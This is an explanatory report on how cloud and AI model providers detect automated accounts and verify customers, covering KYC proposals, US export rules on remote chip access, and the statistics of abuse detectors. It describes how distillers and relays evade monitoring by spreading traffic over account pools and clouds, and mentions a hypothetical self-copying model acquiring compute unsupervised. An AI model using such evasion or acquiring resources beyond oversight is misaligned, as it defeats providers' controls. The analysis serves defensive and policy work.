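# Identifying automated accounts and verifying the identity and use of cloud compute customers

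## Kinds of customers and what a provider can see of them

A provider is a company that rents out computing power over the internet, as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft do, or sells online access to its AI models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Many of its customers are strangers who signed up on a web page, and many of those rarely use the service by hand because they connect their own software to it and leave it running. Some customers come to commit fraud, attack other people's computers or copy a model that the provider spent a great deal to build.

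A provider can tell these customers apart in two ways. It can establish who a customer is, and often who owns or controls it. This is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, after the practice of banks. It can also monitor what the account does. Either method can let an abuser through or shut out a customer who did nothing wrong.

### Four ways to buy

In the most basic kind of cloud service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents servers, storage or specialised AI chips and runs its own software on them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that renting out chips allows finer control than selling them, because a cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold.

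Customers of a model API buy a model's answers instead of renting machines. An application programming interface (API) lets a program call a service. The customer's program sends a prompt, a model on the provider's machines produces the answer, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of a word that models read and write. Each call carries an API key, a secret credential that ties it to an account.

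Subscriptions suit people who type into a web page or app and pay a monthly fee. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid subscribers from using the service "through automated or non-human means" unless they use an API key or have Anthropic's explicit permission. The terms also forbid lending the account, reselling the service and using it to train competing models.

A customer can also buy access to a model from a company other than its maker. The large clouds offer other companies' models alongside their own servers, on one bill. Less reputable sellers include relays, which pass their customers' requests through accounts they hold with a provider, so the provider deals with the relay's accounts and not with the people who wrote the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services of this kind, which resell its model Claude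 to laboratories in China, where Anthropic does not sell it.

### Human or machine, permitted or abusive

An automated account is an account that software operates. Lawful automation is automated use that the account holder is entitled to and that the provider's terms allow. Both people and software use accounts in permitted and abusive ways, so whether an account is automated and whether its use is permitted are separate questions.

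| | Permitted | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the account | A student asks a chatbot to explain a proof | A fraudster opens an account by hand with someone else's card |
| Software operates the account | A shop's program sorts the day's mail through an API | A script opens hundreds of accounts and harvests a model's answers |

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, draws the same distinction in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026): "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Whether a use is permitted depends on law and contract, and can't be determined from the traffic alone. A program that logs in to a personal Claude subscription and sends fifty questions an hour breaks Anthropic's consumer terms, but running the same program with an API key is ordinary use.

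Providers still have reason to check at sign-up whether a visitor is a human or a machine. An honest customer needs only one or a few accounts, but someone who expects bans needs a steady supply. Anthropic described reseller networks that replaced each account it banned with a new one. If software fills in the sign-up form thousands of times, that is some evidence of abuse as well as automation. Signs of automation from a single visitor are weaker evidence of abuse, because some blind people browse with software that reads the page to them, and other people now have an AI assistant browse for them.

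Providers issue API keys so that programs can call the model. Even a perfect detector of automated use would therefore flag nearly every paying API customer and barely help tell them apart. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks on APIs have to cope with a high volume of small requests, often generated by programs.

AI agents complicate the question further. An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. It may use a website through an ordinary browser, as a person does. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, argue that a detector with only the labels "human" and "bot" has no suitable label for such a visitor, and they add a third. Even a correct third label doesn't settle whether to allow the agent. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that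 books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. It matters more whether anybody is responsible for the agent. In a footnote, Egan and Heim raised the case of a model that behaves like a computer worm, acquiring computing power to copy itself with nobody responsible for it. They wanted safeguards to ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

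### Distillation and other abuses

Distillation is the abuse that is hardest to identify with a simple test. The distiller sends a large number of prompts to a stronger AI model, stores the answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. AI companies do this lawfully with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it becomes abuse when somebody does it to another company's model against that company's terms. According to an Anthropic statement in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the most valuable material is the reasoning that the model writes out before it responds.

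Distillers want so many answers that a single account would stand out, so they use an account pool, which is a set of accounts or keys run by one operator. Honest companies also have pools. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, points out that each account in a distiller's pool looks like an ordinary user. A single prompt also reveals little about its purpose. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt from such campaigns, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Thousands of people could have typed it in good faith, and its purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

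Some customers pay with stolen cards, and the provider bears the loss when the real cardholder objects. Attackers use models or rented servers to break into other computers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals among those who used Claude in cyber operations. Some customers run chips to mine cryptocurrency without the consent of the provider or the real account holder, which requires no AI model. Others want chips that export controls prevent them from buying. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that the American rules of the time restricted the sale of advanced chips but not their remote rental.

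Detecting automation does not show whether a customer is breaking the provider's terms, as three hypothetical customers illustrate. A start-up spreads its nightly tests over ten API keys. A laboratory has an AI agent that rents more chips whenever its queue of waiting jobs grows. A relay runs forty accounts on behalf of customers it hides from the provider. Software sends the traffic in all three cases, so a detector of automation would put them in one class. The start-up and the laboratory are allowed to do this, but the relay is breaking the provider's terms if they forbid resale, even if all its customers ask harmless questions.

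Start-ups are the customers most at risk from a careless detector. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested ways of finding pools by the timing of their requests. Khilar included in the test traffic an honest company that spread one queue of jobs over ten keys, because it "looks exactly like a campaign".

### The layers of signal

A provider meets the evidence about a customer in a rough order, from the sign-up form down to the chip.

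1. Identity documents and ownership records, such as a passport or the name of the person who ultimately controls a firm, go to the company that sells the service and to any verification firm it hires.
2. Payment details, such as a card number and billing address, reach whichever company bills the customer, along with its bank or card processor.
3. Network and device data, such as the IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), the type of device and its language, reach every server that the customer's machine contacts.
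4. Conduct in the browser, meaning mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing, is open to the website whose page the visitor is using, if that page records it.
5. The content of requests passes through the hands of whoever runs the model, who can screen it as far as contract and privacy law allow.
6. The timing of requests, from the moment a prompt arrives to the moment the answer ends, also lies in the logs of whoever runs the model.
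7. Chip telemetry, the measurements that a machine reports about itself, such as power draw and memory use, goes to the operator of the data centre.

Providers often combine several of these readings into a fingerprint. A browser fingerprint uses properties of a browser and its machine, such as fonts and screen size, to help recognise the browser on a later visit. A behavioural fingerprint is a recognisable pattern in how an account or visitor acts, such as typing rhythm or the spacing of requests. Cloudflare warns that websites can use the same data both to prevent abuse and to track people for advertising.

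Some kinds of customer information are much easier to falsify than others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small computing providers and on conversations with people in the industry. It reports that providers already hold names, addresses, card data and device details, but that customers can fake much of this. Customers can hardly alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how many hours, which the provider keeps for billing. Power and chip readings fall in between, because a customer can disguise its workload, though doing so would probably slow it down. Providers are by design unable to see the customer's code and data. The records that are hardest to falsify therefore reveal little about who the customer is or what it wants.

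A provider can calculate how much computing a customer does without opening the customer's files. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed in use, the seconds of use and the number of chips. If the laboratory's agent rents 100 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at half their peak speed for a day, the total is about 4.3 × 10^21 operations. If the agent rents half of the chips elsewhere, each provider sees only half of the total.

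Which layers a provider can see depends on what the customer buys. An API customer's programs make no mouse movements, so the browser layer covers only the sign-up page and account settings. Renting hardware removes the content layer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that content screening is workable where the provider serves the model, but that screening customers who run their own models might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, which keeps data sealed while a machine processes it. The laboratory's agent may fall under two providers at once. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that an agent which calls a hosted model leaves a log entry against an account with the model's vendor. The vendor could then hold the prompts in which the agent decided to rent chips, while the cloud company has only a record of the rental.

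Even where a layer exists, the provider may keep little of it. Ansari compared the documentation of four large vendors in May 2026 and found that all of them tie requests to an authenticated account, but that this falls short of a full KYC check. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of retention. Google's standard retention period is 90 days. Prompts may therefore be gone before an investigation starts.

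When a customer buys through another cloud, what each company can see depends on the product. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS handles sign-in and billing for that product, while Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for renting models, AWS runs Claude itself, and AWS's *Data protection* page states that model makers have no access to logs, prompts or answers. But in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers could use this model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be retained for 30 days with human review. AWS's *Data retention* page now lists that mode as legacy, alongside another in which AWS reviews the content and does not share it with the model maker. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse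 detection*, AWS retains all traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days for automated checks.

A relay can take advantage of this without special skill. If it holds twenty accounts with Anthropic and twenty on Amazon Bedrock, neither company has all forty in its logs. Anthropic found reseller networks that spread traffic over its API and third-party clouds, and it has begun to share technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies.

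No single layer of evidence can both identify automated accounts and verify customers' identity and use. Browser behavior mostly helps show whether a visitor is human. Payment and ownership records help with fraud and export rules, but they don't show whether an account is automated. Timing can show that forty accounts share machinery, as in Khilar's work, but not why they share it.

*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of combining them by comparing a simulated distillation account with a simulated honest heavy user. The researchers chose the figures for both accounts, so they reflect expert assumptions rather than real traffic. Both accounts have four or five sessions a day, with some 25 to 33 requests in each, and both send prompts that look harmless to a safety filter. But the distiller sends 95% of its requests through the API, compared with the honest user's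 25%, spaces them far more regularly and phrases them from a template. Most of these differences would disappear if the honest user were the start-up running its nightly tests, which also come through the API, on a schedule, in near-identical wording. The start-up differs from the distiller in what it does with the answers, which the provider cannot see because it happens on the start-up's own machines.

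## Laws and proposals for identifying cloud customers

In October 2023, no American law required cloud companies to identify the customers renting their AI chips. Egan and Heim pointed out this gap when they proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for the largest customers. In January 2024, the United States government drafted rules that would have covered foreign customers of almost every kind of rented server. A different rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It is an export control on chips, and it concerns large customers with ties to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

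Laws and policy papers are good evidence of what a government wants companies to check and who is liable if they don't, but weak evidence of whether the checks work, because legal texts don't include counts of abusers caught or honest customers turned away. The checks rely mostly on names, addresses, owners and payment details, which don't reveal automation. They help against abuse that depends on who the customer is, such as a sanctioned firm renting chips, but much less against a customer with valid identity documents who uses the service to break into other people's computers.

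### The case for checking the largest customers

When Egan and Heim wrote, some members of Congress wanted to ban Chinese remote access to controlled chips outright. Egan and Heim thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They also thought it unnecessary, because a Chinese firm that rents a handful of advanced chips gains little and the provider can cut it off if its use grows. They therefore proposed controlling the amount of access instead of banning it.

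The scheme is based on the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips perform, which a provider can work out from its billing records. Checks would begin at roughly the amount of computing used to train the leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have passed that threshold in 2023.

A provider would ask a customer approaching the threshold for proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the firm or own at least a quarter of it. It would check the answers against government registries and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would only run a finished model but whose usage looked like training. The government would define a "high-risk" profile, and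 providers would report customers who fitted it. Warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, directors with close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing than the best existing models had needed.

Egan and Heim based their design on banking rules and described the problems with those rules. American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Customers learned to split deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. US financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to spend far less because so few customers would reach the proposal's threshold.

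They conceded that a provider doesn't know in advance how much computing a customer will use. They answered that anyone who wants thousands of linked chips has to negotiate with a sales team, and that automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would catch the rest. They expected few customers to be near the threshold, since most use far less computing or far more. They also conceded that a customer's total overstates the size of any one model, because developers may use two to four times as much computing in the whole process as in the final training run.

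Other weaknesses are harder to repair. A customer can divide a large job among several providers. The providers could share information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Shell companies can hide the real owner. Customers' statements of purpose are difficult to verify, and experiments would have to show whether a provider can recognise training from the outside. Some dangerous models, including specialised ones that could help design toxic chemicals, need so little computing that no sensible threshold would cover them.

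Egan and Heim also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. They noted that the computing used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. If that pace held for three years, the frontier in October 2026 would be 8 to 64 times higher than a threshold set at the frontier in October 2023, and many more customers would face checks. Better algorithms, however, could justify a lower threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing.

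### What the 2024 proposal would have required

Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for all customers who rent servers and heavier ones above the threshold. The light checks already had a legal basis in an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators arrive. A second order, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, added foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, turned the two orders into a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

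The draft applied to American providers of IaaS, including those offering free trials. BIS interpreted the term broadly, to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. But the definition required that customers be able to run their choice of software, so it would probably not have covered a company that only sells a model's answers. The draft would not have affected the start-up with ten API keys. A foreign laboratory that rents chips would have faced checks even if an AI agent placed the orders, because the draft defined the customer as the person or organisation that signs the contract.

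Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. It would have started by collecting each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Heim and colleagues reported that customers can fake much of this information. BIS left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

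The provider would then have decided whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rest of the regulation would not have applied. The draft required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, but this step was its weakest point, because an abuser who passed as American would have escaped the stricter checks. BIS asked the public whether the listed information would allow providers to tell foreign customers from American ones.

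The proposed rule would have required foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners to prove who they were. Providers could have used documents, other methods or both, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. For customers they could not verify, their programs would have had to state when they would refuse the account, allow limited use under closer monitoring, or close it. The programs would also have had to offer some redress to honest customers who failed the check. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and told BIS every year how often verification had failed.

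The draft made the original provider responsible for its resellers. A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have needed an identification program of the same standard, and the provider would have had to give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If a reseller had no proper program and did not fix this, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. These reseller rules were the closest the draft came to addressing relays, but the draft covered only rented infrastructure.

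Providers could also have applied for an exemption, which would have required them to run an approved program for deterring abuse. The program would have looked for "red flags" such as suspicious identity papers, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. BIS would have accepted this monitoring of conduct in place of identity checks. The exemption would not have covered reports on AI training.

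The reporting requirement was the part of the draft closest to Egan and Heim's proposal. A provider that knew a foreign customer was using its service to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have named the customer and its owners, estimated the number of operations, given the start and end dates, and described the chips and the security around the finished model. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, but the draft contained no numerical threshold because BIS meant to define the technical conditions in later notices. A job could also become reportable during training. In one of BIS's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and adjustments during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

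The Secretary of Commerce would also have been able to block or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a particular country, if there were reasonable grounds to think that they used American servers for attacks. Each measure would have lasted up to a year unless renewed.

India had gone further in one respect, by requiring providers to identify all their customers, including its own citizens. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years after the customer left. Providers therefore did not first have to sort customers by nationality.

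### Objections, replies and cost

In September 2021, BIS asked for comments on that year's order. It received 21 and responded to them in the 2024 draft. Some commenters argued that the checks would fail because skilled attackers can get past identity verification. BIS recorded this objection but did not answer it directly. The objection is serious because the order's targets were among the people most likely to have convincing false papers. The best reply is probably that false papers take time and money to get, and attackers who change servers often would have to spend both repeatedly. Neither BIS nor these commenters offered figures.

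Commenters asked BIS to leave out the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and it agreed. Commenters disagreed over whether to interpret "infrastructure" broadly, to catch as many attackers as possible, or narrowly, to spare companies that mainly sell finished software. BIS chose a broad interpretation. Other commenters feared that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. BIS answered that it would weigh the competitive harm before blocking any person or country.

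Several commenters worried that the proposal might conflict with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exception, and the draft required providers to limit who could see the records. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, still told BIS that the proposal had "fatal flaws". It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies, internet users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial data, and ultimately national security.

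BIS estimated that the regulation would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, depending mainly on how many firms it covered. For the low figure, BIS assumed 25 providers. For the high one, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though it did not expect the regulation to affect most of them. The table breaks down the estimate, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7%. At 3%, the low total falls to the $270,672 that BIS quoted.

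| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the regulation | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing the identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Instructing foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
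| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The low estimate is hard to believe. BIS put each check at about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, and assumed that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed one. That seems very few for a large cloud company that accepts sign-ups from around the world. At $39 each, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks unless it automated them. The estimate also leaves out the customers' own time and any business lost to foreign competitors. As for benefits, BIS said it lacked the data to put a value on the attacks that the regulation would prevent.

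It is unclear whether BIS ever issued a final version of its 2024 draft rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reseller checks and the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order was a separate basis for the identity checks. The November 2026 rule amends the export regulations, while the 2024 draft would have changed a different set of rules.

### From chip exports to rented chips

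In October 2023 BIS export controls barred sales of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were for an entity headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand then moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could rent chips there that they could not buy.

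BIS first approached the problem by controlling the export of some trained models under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set chip quotas for most countries. A cloud company that helped a customer export such a model without a licence risked liability for aiding the violation, so BIS advised providers to ask customers whether they intended to export the models they trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

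A January 2026 BIS rule on chip licences required assurance that the buyer would use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Applicants also had to list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The general rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered,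 in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of these countries.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* similarly equates the old quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. It would therefore take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or about 380 newer chips with twice the TPP.

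Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on operations over time, while BIS counts how much hardware a customer can use at once. The provider therefore doesn't have to predict how long a job will run, but a customer who rents 700 of these chips for years never reaches the threshold. The BIS threshold is also much lower than the old one for training reports, which was 10^26 operations. If 760 such chips ran at half their peak speed, they would need more than eight years to perform that many. The rule thus covers companies far smaller than the leading AI developers, provided they have the relevant headquarters or parent.

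The law firms' summaries leave some doubt about how to count computing power towards the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes computing power provided "to or for a company", which suggests a separate total for each customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to the power accessible to such "entities" across the data centre, which could mean a combined total. If ten Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, each is far below the threshold under the first reading, but together they exceed it under the second. Under both summaries, capacity in linked data centres, which share computing resources or workloads, counts together, so an operator can't escape the rule by placing half of one cluster in another building. A customer who rents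 from several unconnected operators may still stay below the threshold with each, which is another form of structuring.

The law firms also differ on who is covered. Jones Day includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in the listed countries, whereas the official summary and most other accounts go by where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. On the narrower reading, ownership matters mainly because data centres have to collect information about it. A Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder might need no licence, but the data centre would still have to ask about the shareholder.

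### Who has to ask, and what happens if nobody answers

Most of the rule depends on the meaning of "knowledge". In the export regulations, this includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and the authorities may infer it when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A chip supplier that suspects a new data centre in Malaysia will serve a Chinese laboratory therefore cannot avoid liability by not asking who will use it.

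The supplier must therefore find out whether the data centre's customers are covered companies, and keep records of the data centre's checks on them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign. Jones Day explains that unless the supplier resolves it, the law presumes that the supplier had knowledge and needed a licence. A data centre with poor records may find it difficult to buy chips, which puts pressure on data centres to identify their customers without BIS having to inspect each one. However, the quality of the checks depends on companies that want to make the sale. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, so a reseller with headquarters in Singapore doesn't remove the need for a licence if the computing power goes to a Chinese company.

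Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later provides computing power above the threshold to covered companies. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Jones Day adds that a licence is needed when remote customers use the chips to train or supply models for covered companies. This retains some of the earlier concern with exported models, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed the separate control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

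BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasoned that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception is sensible but hard to enforce, because recommender systems can run on the same kind of chips as other AI models and a data centre normally can't see its customers' code. It would have to rely on the customer's word or on outward signs of what the chips are doing.

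The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they report to BIS. The official summary concerns exports to overseas data centres, so the remote-access control does not appear to apply to chips that stay in the United States. The 2024 draft would have required providers to identify customers such as a Chinese company renting servers in Virginia.

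### The dispute over legal authority

The strongest legal objection to the new rule comes from earlier advice by BIS itself, which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice: "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS had reasoned that a company renting out computing power doesn't ship the user any goods, software or technology. Many cloud companies relied on this advice.

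BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when the rule came out. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a change in the statute. If BIS did need one, it has claimed by regulation a power that Congress had not yet granted.

BIS can argue that the rule still controls hardware, because it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips for a particular use. Export law has long allowed controls based on what the buyer will do with the goods. This argument is strong for a new shipment to a data centre whose operator plans to serve a Chinese company. It is weaker for chips already installed abroad, especially if the operator already served the same customer before the rule and neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale says the rule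 appears to regulate the rental service itself, including services that foreign companies provide outside the United States.

BIS maintains that the restriction predates the rule, because the 2023 ban on chips "for an entity" in China already covered chips in a third country that served a Chinese company remotely. That reading would help with the problem of installed chips, because those rentals would have needed a licence all along. In its announcement, BIS (2026) therefore presents the rule as a way to stop companies circumventing "existing restrictions". It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its issue, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government agencies had disagreed about it.

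The claim that the ban dates from 2023 is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice and with BIS's support for a new statute. A data centre in Malaysia that rented chips to a Chinese firm in 2024, relying on the American government's public statements, may now learn that it was breaking the law. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would have clear authority over future rentals, but the dispute over earlier ones would remain.

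## What theory says about telling accounts apart

A provider that has collected names, payment records and logs still has to decide which accounts to act on. Probability theory limits how well any detector can tell any two groups of accounts apart, whether they are people and scripts or a start-up's scripts and a distiller's. These limits are certain wherever their assumptions hold, but real customers rarely fit the assumptions exactly. A provider also can't learn from theory how many abusers there are or how differently they behave from other customers.

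### Rare abusers and false alarms

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and a detector that catches 90% of abusers and flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. A paper by Khilar cites a provider that reports a false-positive rate (the share of innocent accounts flagged) below 0.1%. The detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive.

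| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 5,000 | 500 |
| Abusers the detector catches (90%) | 4,500 | 450 |
| Innocent accounts | 995,000 | 999,500 |
| Innocent accounts it flags (0.1%) | 995 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 4,500 / 5,495 = 82% | 450 / 1,450 = 31% |

At the lower base rate, the same detector flags more than twice as many honest customers as abusers. Catching all 500 abusers would raise its precision to only 33%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 82%.

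This argument has been familiar in computer security since Axelsson's 2000 article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Axelsson expected that staff who received too many false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

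The calculation assumes that the provider knows the base rate, but the provider can only count the abusers it has found. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. A cloud company could, for example, check requests for hundreds of chips more closely than requests for one.

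An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences among innocent customers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of one detector's alerts were correct. That share was 11.7% if all the innocent cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. Innocent cloud customers who resemble attackers include start-ups that run tests every night. If 10,000 of the million accounts belong to such companies and all 1,000 false alarms fall on them, their false-positive rate is 10%.

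Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms less than it seems to. If each flags 1% of innocent accounts and their mistakes are independent, both flag only about 100 innocent accounts in a million. But if 2,000 honest companies send bulk requests that always trigger both detectors, the provider gets at least 2,000 false alarms.

Linking accounts can work much better. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) studied past fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. In one case, a simple warning sign had a precision of only 16% when used alone. The paper then counted how often the sign appeared among each merchant's customers. It was uncommon among most merchants' customers, but the fraudsters had to send their money somewhere, and their accounts converged on a few merchants. Flagging accounts through those merchants raised precision above 91% and still caught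 over 99% of the known fraudsters. This worked because the money passed through the company's own system. A distiller's accounts deliver their answers to a computer that the provider can't see, so the provider has to find something else the accounts share, such as a payment card.

### Groups that behave alike

If abusive and honest groups behave in exactly the same way, no detector can tell them apart by behaviour. Khilar proved a simple version of this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, for a detector that looks at all accounts together and each week either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of weeks without abuse in which it raises an alarm. Suppose an honest group whose requests look exactly like the abusive group's appears in a share *p* of weeks. The detector then catches the abusive group with probability at most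 *a*/*p*.

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and an honest group appears in 5% of weeks, then 1,000 weeks without abuse include 50 weeks with the honest group and at most 10 alarms. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 50 weeks, the detector raises an alarm only 20% of the time when the honest group appears. Because it cannot distinguish a week with the abusive group from a week with the honest one, it also catches the abusers at most 20% of the time.

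A provider can catch more abusers by accepting more false alarms, but those false alarms all fall on the same honest group. To catch the abusive group 90% of the time, the provider would have to raise an alarm in 90% of the weeks in which the honest group appears. If the honest group appears every week, as is likely at a large provider, a provider with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch the abusive group at most 1% of the time. If the honest group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, *a*/*p* at that false-alarm rate is greater than one and the theorem sets no limit.

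The theorem requires the two groups' requests to have identical statistical patterns, and the honest group's presence must not depend on what other customers do that week. Khilar considers relays the hardest case because they forward requests that real people wrote. But a relay that mixes many people's sessions in one account could still look different from an ordinary user, and Khilar did not simulate relays. *Automated Detection of Automated Traffic* (Herley, 2022) makes the opposite assumption, that abusive traffic never precisely matches honest traffic. Its method also needs some categories of traffic to be free of abuse, to show what honest traffic looks like. Under those conditions, it found clusters of automated behaviour in web requests and Twitter accounts without labelled examples.

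A detector can miss an abusive group even if no honest group looks exactly like it. Students with the same homework or a company's scripts may look coordinated, and the detector's threshold has to be above nearly all such groups. If 20 of them appear in an average week and the provider wants false alarms in only 1% of weeks, an abusive group has to look more suspicious than all but about one in 2,000 honest groups to be detected. That figure is a rough guide because it assumes that honest groups are independent. Khilar's data contradicted this assumption for one of the main detectors, whose threshold stayed flat as the number of accounts grew.

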